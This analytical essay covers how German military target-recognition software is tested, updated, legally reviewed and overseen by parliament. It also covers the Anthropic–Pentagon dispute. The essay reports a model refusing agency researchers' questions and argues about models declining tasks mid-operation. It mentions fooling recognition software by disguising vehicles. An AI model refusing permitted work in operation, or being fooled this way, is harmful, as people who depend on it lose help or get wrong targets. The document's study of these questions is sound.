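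Engineers first divide their data into three sets. They adjust the model on training data, check it on validation data and measure its final performance on test data. A model can memorise the pictures it trained on, so a high score on those pictures is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. The BMVg requires engineers to keep the three sets permanently apart.

Independent specialists then validate the system under conditions fixed in advance. They check its accuracy, how well it handles altered inputs, and what it does when something goes wrong. For software that finds launchers, they might add fog to the images or cut the camera feed. Quality tests measure average performance, but a high-risk system must also, at a minimum, pass tests that allow no failures.

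The system then undergoes a conformity check, which covers ethics as well as law. If it passes, the Bundeswehr can issue the authorisation for use (*Genehmigung zur Nutzung*) required to put it into operation. Once the system is in service, automated monitoring tracks its outputs, and a reporting system is to collect reports of serious unintended effects. Monitoring can immediately detect that the software has started to flag twice as many vehicles, but somebody must find out what the vehicles were to determine how many of the flags are wrong.

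After retraining, the new version must be validated again against the same requirements, even during a mission. But the ministry requires a new conformity check only after "substantial" changes, and it does not define "substantial" or specify when the Bundeswehr must renew an authorisation.

### What zero failures prove

K-9000/102 gives neither a number of trials for the zero-failure tests nor a failure rate that they should rule out. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, testers rule out any p that would produce such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The limit lies where

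(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 100 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 percent. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 clean trials. A short clean test is much weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that fails once in every 50 uses would still get through 100 trials without a failure about 13 percent of the time.

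Testers also have to define what counts as a failure. In the earlier town example, the software wrongly flagged 3 percent of civilian objects. If each of those errors counted as a failure, the software would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing even 100 trials on civilian objects without one. The ministry presumably means something narrower, such as continuing an attack after an abort command or labelling a marked ambulance as a launcher.

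A strict test will also reject some good systems. One that fails once in 10,000 uses, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. Testers could allow one failure and run about 4,750 trials instead. They would have to choose that rule before they start, because otherwise suppliers whose systems fail the short test will ask for the long one.

The formula is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the intended use. At 25 frames a second, 3,000 pictures from one drone video show two minutes of the same few vehicles, so they are closer to a handful of independent trials than to 3,000.

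### Weekly updates and a worn-out test set

If engineers update the software every week and each version must meet the 1 in 1,000 standard, testers need 3,000 trials without a failure each week, or 156,000 a year. This may be manageable for a recognition model, since two people could label 3,000 new pictures in a little over three working days at one minute a picture. If each trial includes an officer who spends half an hour checking a flag, 3,000 trials take 1,500 hours, a week's work for about 38 officers. That many trials with live munitions would be impossible. An army can therefore test the model every week, but it cannot establish such a low failure rate every week for the model and its users together.

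Combining trials from successive versions does not solve the problem. Sixty clean trials a week come to 3,120 in a year, but that total describes an average over 52 versions. The version now in use has only 60 trials, which put an upper bound of about 5 percent on its failure rate. Earlier results are useful evidence if engineers can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, but that is usually in doubt.

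Testing every version on the same pictures can make the software look more reliable than it is. Suppose the first version fails on 30 of 3,000 test pictures, a rate of 1 percent. The engineers study the 30 failures, add similar pictures to the training data and retest on the same 3,000 until a version passes them all. The formula would put that version's failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but its rate on new pictures might still be close to 1 percent, because the engineers have corrected the model for the test pictures in particular.

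This can happen even if the engineers never see the pictures and learn only whether a version passed. They will keep the versions that pass, and some of those will have passed by luck. A version with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of passing a 3,000-trial test. If engineers submit 14 such versions, each tested on fresh pictures, at least one is more likely than not to pass.

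The German defence ministry (BMVg) bans the use of test data for training or validation and wants test sets updated at fixed intervals. That helps, but the ministry does not say how long the intervals should be. If the software changes weekly and testers replace the test images once a year, they will test 52 versions on the same images. Independent testers could keep the images secret, count how often each set is used and retire it after a few uses.

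### Which uses the EU's AI Act still covers

Civilian law has its own rules for systems that change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone who makes a system high-risk by modifying it may become its new provider and take on new duties. Engineers who adapt a recognition model solely for combat do not take on those duties, because the Act exempts purely military uses.

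The EU AI Act's explanatory text, reprinted by the German defence ministry (BMVg), gives two main reasons for exempting military AI: national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for AI in military activities, including the use of lethal force. The ministry's lawyers add that disclosure duties would conflict with military secrecy. The strength of the argument from international law depends on the checks that law requires, and none of its rules sets a number of trials or a schedule for new test data.

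Since the exemption depends on the purpose, the same program can be exempt in one place and covered in another.

| Use | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The Bundeswehr looks for rocket launchers in war or in an exercise | No |
| The Bundeswehr adapts a civilian image program for that purpose | No |
| Police borrow the launcher software to look for smugglers | Yes, for that use |
| Soldiers use it to find stranded people after a flood | Yes, for that use |
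| Scientists build and use a model solely for research | No |

The Act's requirements then depend on the system's risk category. Whoever switches a military system to a civilian purpose must make sure that it complies. The Bundeswehr may therefore face more civilian paperwork when it uses software to find people on roofs than when it uses software to find targets. In January 2025 the ministry's lawyers knew of no court ruling on the exemption. They expected courts to read it narrowly and advised staff to justify each borderline case.

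### The legal weapons review

The legal weapons review is the main check that international law requires for exempt software. *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* (ICRC) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States is not a party but reviews weapons as a matter of policy.

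A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own legal review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's. The review covers only the law, not efficiency or ethics. A system could therefore pass the review and still be incompatible with Innere Führung, and the ministry's conformity check would have to detect that incompatibility.

Reviewers can approve a weapon for use only under certain conditions. Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of these conditions, but it is based on tests of one version of the software. An update might improve the vehicle's performance in rain and make it worse at dusk, and a commander with the old checklist would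 then trust the vehicle at dusk when they shouldn't.

Buchan also worries that engineers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Luck is unlikely to explain 3,000 independent trials without a failure, but his concern is stronger for conditions that the trials left out. For example, an enemy could alter the appearance of a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport, and no number of tests on ordinary buses would reveal this weakness.

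### Does decision-support software need a weapons review?

The treaty does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". On Buchan's reading, a weapon is an instrument for attacks. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method is the general way a force uses either. He counts the Israeli system Lavender as a means of warfare because it helps people identify targets, even though people make the final decision. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

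Lawyers cannot review everything that helps an army to attack, which includes weather forecasts and telephones. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* notes that states have to choose which military uses of AI to review. A post on the blog of the ICRC (2022) favours a wide review of "technologies of warfare", because the choice of other technologies may affect what armed forces can do as much as the choice of weapons. Buchan's test seems more workable. It requires a review for a program that ranks targets but not for a road map, unless an update adds launcher symbols to the map.

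The BMVg mentions the Article 36 review when discussing weapon systems that contain AI, so a separate program that only proposes targets might not get one. The ministry may review such programs anyway, since it applies international humanitarian law to all its AI, but it could remove the doubt with one sentence in the upcoming regulations.

### Which changes need a new legal review?

Buchan treats an existing system as new once it changes materially. Software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if it gains the ability to pursue an enemy on the enemy's networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He therefore rejects continuous review over a system's whole life, which Australia plans for autonomous weapons. British guidance from 2016 falls between these two positions and requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

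Buchan's standard works for the drone because an engineer can see that a lighter frame doesn't affect the targeting. When a model is retrained, engineers can't judge the effects from the size of the change. Retraining it on a few hundred pictures of tyres may alter how it labels tractors, and nobody will know until they test it. In practice, the army therefore has to test every version before lawyers can decide whether the change is material, which brings Buchan's position closer to Australia's.

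The following answers apply his standard to launcher-finding software.

| Change | New legal review? |
|---|---|
| Faster computer, identical outputs in tests | No |
| Retraining on tanks with tyres | Only if tests show new kinds of error or more errors near civilians |
| A new target type, such as persons | Yes |
| Use in towns instead of open country | Yes, unless the first review covered towns |
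| A lower minimum score for a flag | Yes, if it flags many more civilian objects |
| Connection to a munition that attacks without further approval | Yes |
| A new treaty that binds Germany | Yes, for the systems it affects |

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests that states can learn from their reviews of cyber weapons, which also change after the first approval. The legal reviewers have to hear about anything that should trigger a new review. The BMVg runs the weapons review separately from the conformity check, so testers could discover that the software wrongly flags tractors twice as often as before without anyone telling the reviewers. A rule that sends them such results automatically would cost very little.

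Finding time for a review is harder. Buchan accepts that a commander and a legal adviser could in principle carry one out, but doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to review AI. If the enemy puts tyres on its tanks overnight, specialists in Germany may have only hours to decide, so they must do most of the work beforehand.

### Ways to keep pace

Engineers have several ways to release updates quickly without dropping every check.

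| Method | In the tyre example | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic regression tests | A computer runs the new version on stored cases that earlier versions handled correctly | Errors that nobody has stored |
| Changes approved in advance | Lawyers and testers permit retraining on new camouflage, within set limits | Small changes that add up |
| Staged release | One battalion gets the update first | Rare errors, and errors that nobody notices |
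| Rollback | Engineers restore the previous version | Strikes that have already happened |

Regression tests can run overnight and are good at catching old faults that return. But they reuse the same cases by design, so passing all n tests does not support a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate.

Approving some updates in advance is probably the best way to deal with the lawyers' lack of time. They could permit retraining on listed vehicle types, as long as the minimum score and the display stay the same and the false-alarm rate rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Engineers would have to measure that rise against the version the lawyers reviewed. If they compared each version only with the previous one, ten permitted updates could raise the rate from 3 to 5 percent, which would mean 49 false flags instead of 29 in the town with 980 civilian objects.

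A staged release limits the damage from a bad update but may not reveal it. If a fault affects one flag in 1,000 and the first battalion handles 200 flags in two days, the fault has about an 18 percent chance of appearing in that time, and somebody would still have to recognise it. It would be safer to run the new version in the background first, so that testers can compare its flags with the old version's before any officer acts on them.

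Rollback works well if the old version is still usable. Here it would bring back software that cannot detect tanks with tyres, and the commander would have to use one of two faulty versions or neither.

### Officers who know the old version

None of these methods tests how people respond to an update. Officers who have used a program for months learn where it goes wrong. Suppose the old version produces 30 false flags in a day, 25 of them on barns. The officers know about the barns and reject 24 of those flags, but they catch only 1 of the other 5, so they approve 5 false targets. The new version produces only 15 false flags, all on farm trailers. The officers haven't seen this error before and catch only 5 of the 15. They now approve 10 false targets instead of 5, although the new version would score better on automatic tests.

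The army could tell officers what has changed, for instance that the software now finds tanks with tyres but may confuse them with silage trailers. It could also plant such errors in an exercise before a release. The army cannot hold an exercise every week, so engineers could save up the changes that alter the pattern of errors or the display and release them every few months, after an exercise. Other updates could go out weekly. An urgent fix like the one for tyres could go out at once with a restriction. For example, officers might have to check a second source whenever the software flags a vehicle with tyres, until they have practised with the new version.

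The legal review could also take more account of users. Buchan explains that reviewers assess a system's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse. If the logs show that most officers approve flags after fifteen seconds, this has become the normal use, and the reviewer should assess the system on that basis, even if the army could call it misuse and leave it out of the review. The reviewer might then have to approve the system only with a limit on the number of flags per officer per hour.

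## Parliament, public and suppliers

Whoever limits how many flags an officer may handle in an hour also decides how many enemy launchers the army will miss. That choice is political as well as legal. Innere Führung gives civilians a part in it because soldiers remain citizens and act on behalf of other citizens, who therefore share responsibility for the tools their army uses.

### The argument from the Basic Law

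*Eine gesellschaftliche Verantwortung für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz?*, an essay in the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's volume on AI and Innere Führung, bases parliament's and the public's responsibility for the armed forces on the German constitution. Güler, who writes as a member of the Bundestag, points to three provisions of the Basic Law. The budget must show the size of the armed forces and the outline of their organisation, the defence minister answers to the Bundestag, and the Bundestag decides whether the country is in a state of defence. Güler concludes that members of parliament, as the citizens' representatives, are responsible for everything that concerns the Bundeswehr, including its equipment and missions. She argues that citizens share this responsibility, and that it may extend to buying and using AI.

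The step from parliament to citizens is the weakest in Güler's argument, because people who elect somebody to decide for them may hand over the responsibility along with the decision. The text better supports a duty of politicians to bring as many people as possible into the discussion of how to equip the Bundeswehr, since politicians have to carry out the voters' will.

The idea of the citizen in uniform supports the citizens' own duty more directly. A soldier who kills on the advice of a program does so for the people at home who elected the parliament that paid for the program. It would be unfair if the soldier alone had to ask whether it should have been bought.

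The constitution also gives reasons to buy new equipment. Article 2 protects soldiers' bodily integrity, and Güler infers that soldiers whom parliament sends into danger have a claim to the best possible equipment, including new technology. She thinks restraint suits decisions about deployments, but politicians have wrongly applied it to equipment as well. She also opposes abandoning all restraint on equipment, because the duty to protect soldiers could then become an excuse for passing responsibility on.

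Güler sees no need to discuss AI and Innere Führung as long as software only detects possible targets and a soldier decides whether to fire, since in her view this raises no new legal or ethical questions. This assumption excludes most of the subject from the debate. An officer with fifteen seconds for each target still decides whether to fire, so if citizens debated only weapons that attack by themselves, they would not discuss how much time he should have.

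### What Germans know about their army

Güler believes that citizens are unaware of how far their responsibility goes. She thinks this is partly because young people want to lead individual lives and associate the Bundeswehr with uniformity, and partly because Germans for years saw no enemy who might attack them. She also points to the suspension of conscription. At times in the 1990s, conscription brought more than 150,000 young men a year into the army, and they told their families about it. When she wrote, about 15,000 people a year were joining.

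Her survey figures show that many Germans are distant from the Bundeswehr, though distance is not quite the same as being unaware of a duty. In some surveys, only 25 percent of respondents had heard of Resolute Support, the mission in Afghanistan in which German soldiers served for six years. In 2021, a narrow majority supported stabilisation missions, but a clear majority opposed combat missions. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about three quarters of Germans saw Russia as a military threat.

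None of these figures concerns armed drones or AI, so they do not show whether Germans would accept software that proposes targets. Fear of Russia may make people want such software sooner, but dislike of combat missions may make them distrust it. A useful survey would also have to ask about different uses separately, because someone may approve of automatic defence for a frigate under missile attack but object to a munition that searches a town by itself.

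The debate over armed drones is a better example of public involvement. Keul, Bause and colleagues (2020), in *Keine Beschaffung bewaffneter Drohnen für die Bundeswehr*, a motion by the Greens against buying such drones, describe nearly ten years of debate in parliament, the Bundeswehr and civil society. The churches were very active in it between 2009 and 2013. Güler called the debate redundant, while Grübel and Müller approved of it but wanted an earlier decision. Churches and parties may not represent the majority, but at least they argued in public. Decision-support software has attracted much less attention.

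### Can citizens answer for rules they cannot read?

A sceptic could call the citizens' responsibility nominal, because they cannot answer for secret rules or for software they do not understand.

The history of K-9000/102 supports the complaint about secrecy. On 29 May 2026, seven weeks after the concept came into force, Deutschlandfunk reported that the specialist news service Security Table had a ministry document containing some of the same conditions for human control. The public version, largely based on a classified one, appeared only in August, so citizens apparently first learned of the rules from journalists.

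Some of this secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew the minimum score for a launcher symbol could try to camouflage its vehicles to score just below it. It would gain much less from learning whether a lieutenant needs permission to let a jammed munition keep searching. The ministry could publish the rules for personnel and show the technical thresholds only to members of parliament with clearance. Outsiders cannot tell whether it divided the concept this way.

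Technical difficulty is a weaker objection. In the invented town, officers who only just reached the pass mark of the planted-error test would approve about 17 lawful strikes and 9 unlawful ones. Engineers can estimate those numbers, but they have no special authority to decide whether the result is acceptable. Citizens can form a view on that without understanding neural networks, but they need someone to put the question to them in this form.

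Parliament can also get its own expertise. The Bundestag's research committee produced the technology assessment *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), and its research service wrote the November 2026 study on human control. Both deal with autonomous weapons. Members could order a similar assessment of software that ranks targets, and publish most of it.

### Votes, questions and the Commissioner

The Bundestag votes on deployments abroad. On 4 November 2026 it debated Germany's part in Irini, the EU's naval operation in the Mediterranean, for 30 minutes. According to the Bundestag's *Fortsetzung des Bundeswehreinsatzes zur Überwachung des Libyen-Embargos* (2026), the government asked to send up to 300 soldiers until the end of November 2027, at an extra cost of 16.6 million euros. The government's motion also described the soldiers' tasks, which had changed because a UN resolution on inspecting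 ships had lapsed. The AfD and the Left each moved to end the mission, and all three motions went to committee.

The published summary of the government's motion mentions aircraft, satellites and ships, but no software. In future motions, the government could name the decision-support systems the troops will use and state who approves the systems' recommendations. Members could then make their votes depend on this information. This would cover only individual missions. If Germany itself were attacked, the Bundestag would vote on the state of defence, but that vote would not settle how officers choose targets. A smaller Joint Committee would vote instead if parliament could not meet in time.

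Members of parliament can ask about ordinary practice through written questions to the government. They have asked about autonomous weapons since at least September 2022, when the Foreign Office replied for the government (Bundestag, 2022). The answers can lack detail. In its April 2026 answer on drone swarms, for example, the government left open how people would control the defences against them.

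Narrower questions would be harder for the government to avoid. A member of parliament could ask how many machine-generated targets one officer may approve in an hour. The government might classify the figure, but it would have to say so if there were no limit.

The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces may be more useful for overseeing military AI than votes or questions in parliament. Article 45b of the Basic Law created the office, on a Swedish model, to protect fundamental rights and help the Bundestag control the armed forces. The Commissioner cannot also be a member of parliament. Any soldier can write to the Commissioner without going through superiors. An officer who has to approve a target every fifteen seconds could report it the same evening, and similar letters from several units would reveal a problem that members of parliament had not known to ask about.

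Högl's essay with Jüngst shows that the Commissioner's office has already taken an interest in AI. The office still depends on soldiers who notice that something is wrong and are willing to write to it. An officer who trusts the software too much will not complain about it, so the Commissioner would also need to visit staffs and look at their logs.

### The vote of 12 November

The Left's motion asked the government to work internationally for a ban on autonomous weapons and binding regulation of them, according to the Bundestag's *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), published the day before the vote. The Berliner Zeitung reported that the Greens and the Left voted for the motion and all the other groups voted against it.

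The government also wants a ban on weapons beyond human control, so the majority did not reject arms control altogether. There are also serious doubts about what a binding treaty could achieve. Karl-Hans Bläsius, a former computer science professor who wants to keep human control, told the newspaper that no technical means could secure compliance. He would rely on scientific and economic ties, so that violators would harm themselves.

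Support for new law has been broader in Austria than in Germany. According to a motion published by Parlament Österreich (2026), 47 members of the lower house, from four parties, signed a pledge in 2024 to help their governments negotiate rules that reject automated killing. A pledge commits its signatories to little, but only one party besides the one that proposed it supported the German motion.

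The vote left the ministry's concept, which a department head approved, as the main German text on where a person must decide. A ministry must be able to regulate its own business, but if citizens are to answer for military AI through parliament, parliament should have a say in the rule that matters most. The Bundestag could pass a resolution asking the ministry to name, for each weapon, who makes the last decision before an attack. It would not have to wait for a treaty. Stegner, whose party voted against the Left's motion, has asked for clearer rules.

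### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits. Anthropic, the American maker of the language model Claude, kept its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons during talks with the Pentagon over a contract worth up to 200 million dollars. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that the Pentagon insisted on using any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose and would not let private vendors dictate how. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

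Anthropic had not refused all military work. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that Claude was deeply embedded in the military's systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | California | Washington |
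|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | The designation was unlawful retaliation | The designation was a reasonable response to a risk |

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic, Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she noted that Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology only days before he called the company a threat. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

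The D.C. Circuit judges did not dispute that Anthropic meant well. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused a task during a battle. The dissenting judge thought the statute also required malice.

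The two rulings are compatible in substance, because a government can have a real reason to worry that a model may decline a task, and still punish the company mainly for criticising the government in public.

The Washington ruling remains the one that matters for the Pentagon's purchases. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) had already reported on the department's hurried move to other models.

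Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

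The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a television interview of 20 November in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those exclusions are much broader than the two restrictions at the centre of the court cases, so the Pentagon and Anthropic may not agree on what the company refused.

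OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, has published similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon accepted those terms, its quarrel with Anthropic was probably about more than which uses to exclude. It may also have been about who interprets a restriction in a doubtful case, and whether the supplier builds it into the model.

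### Why Daum rejects Palantir

Vice Admiral Daum rejects Palantir's software too, although the company has not refused the Bundeswehr anything. He wants to preserve Germany's sovereignty, which here means that nobody outside the country can restrict or switch off a system the Bundeswehr needs. Buschhaus and Stenglin report that experts regard Palantir's system as mature and that NATO already uses it in its situation centres. The Bundeswehr nevertheless wants to commission a German or European company to develop an equivalent.

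A failure in Ukraine illustrates Daum's fear. In autumn 2026 the satellite reconnaissance that Ukraine gets from a company owned by Elon Musk suddenly stopped working properly. The Ukrainians could no longer intercept some Russian drones, which then hit cities. Sauer said Musk could in effect blackmail Ukraine because he can decide who has access. Buschhaus and Stenglin do not explain what caused the failure, but a country that depends on one foreign supplier is in trouble whether the cause is deliberate or technical.

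Daum and the Pentagon are both concerned that a private company could stop a military operation. The Pentagon demands unrestricted terms from its suppliers, while the Bundeswehr wants a supplier that is subject to German or European law. The German solution will take time because the replacement does not exist yet, and Freuding has pointed to the practical advantages of American products that armies already use.

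Sovereignty also contributes less to Innere Führung than it may seem. German software can fail to show an officer how uncertain its output is as easily as American software can, and a German company can have terms of use. The Bundeswehr could gain bargaining power to insist on access to the code, a log that German investigators can read, and a screen that shows evidence against a proposed target. It would have to write these demands into the contract, because a supplier's nationality does not guarantee any of them.

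### Who should decide on lawful use?

The case for leaving the decision to elected governments is that voters can dismiss them, whereas the public can't vote out a company's directors. Directors also don't see the secret intelligence behind an operation. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander with software from five companies would have to know five lists. A model that declines a task in the middle of an attack also puts soldiers at risk by leaving them without help they had planned on. In Germany, a company that set the limits would also bypass the Bundestag, which Güler says bears the responsibility.

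However, the phrase "any lawful purpose" weakens this case, because it leaves the decision to elected lawmakers only if they have passed laws on the matter. Neither the American directive on autonomous weapons nor Germany's nine conditions require a person to approve each attack. When the rules are this open, officials decide what is lawful, and voters may never hear what they decided.

Suppliers have their own reasons to refuse. They often know a product's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic considers today's models too unreliable to make lethal decisions. A manufacturer who believes that and sells the product for this use anyway would share the blame for the deaths. Suppliers may also refuse on moral grounds. Pfaff was a soldier under orders when he refused to work on software, and the court protected him. A civilian engineer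 owes the army no obedience, so her claim to refuse is at least as good. A company's owners and staff may likewise decide what they want to sell, even though the company itself has no conscience.

Anthropic's supporters want courts to protect that freedom. They include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and Catholic theologians, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing what the Pentagon demands. If a firm can lose its other military business by refusing one use, some suppliers will keep quiet about faults they know of.

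The harm done by a supplier's refusal depends largely on when it refuses. A company that declines before it signs a contract does little harm as long as the army can buy elsewhere. If every capable supplier declined the same use, they would together be setting policy, though their agreement would also be a sign that the software was not ready. A company that changes or disables a system that soldiers already rely on puts them in danger without warning, and no government should accept a contract that allows this.

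A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a public rule because the supplier's owners can reverse it at any time. OpenAI backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, and such legislation would also apply to its competitors.

For the Bundeswehr, much of this could go into an ordinary contract. The supplier would list every task the model declines, and testers would check the list before the brigade depends on the system. The ministry would keep a copy of the model running on its own servers, where the supplier could not alter it. The ministry, not the supplier, would set the time an officer must have for each target, with the Bundestag's approval, and this requirement would apply to whichever company won the contract.
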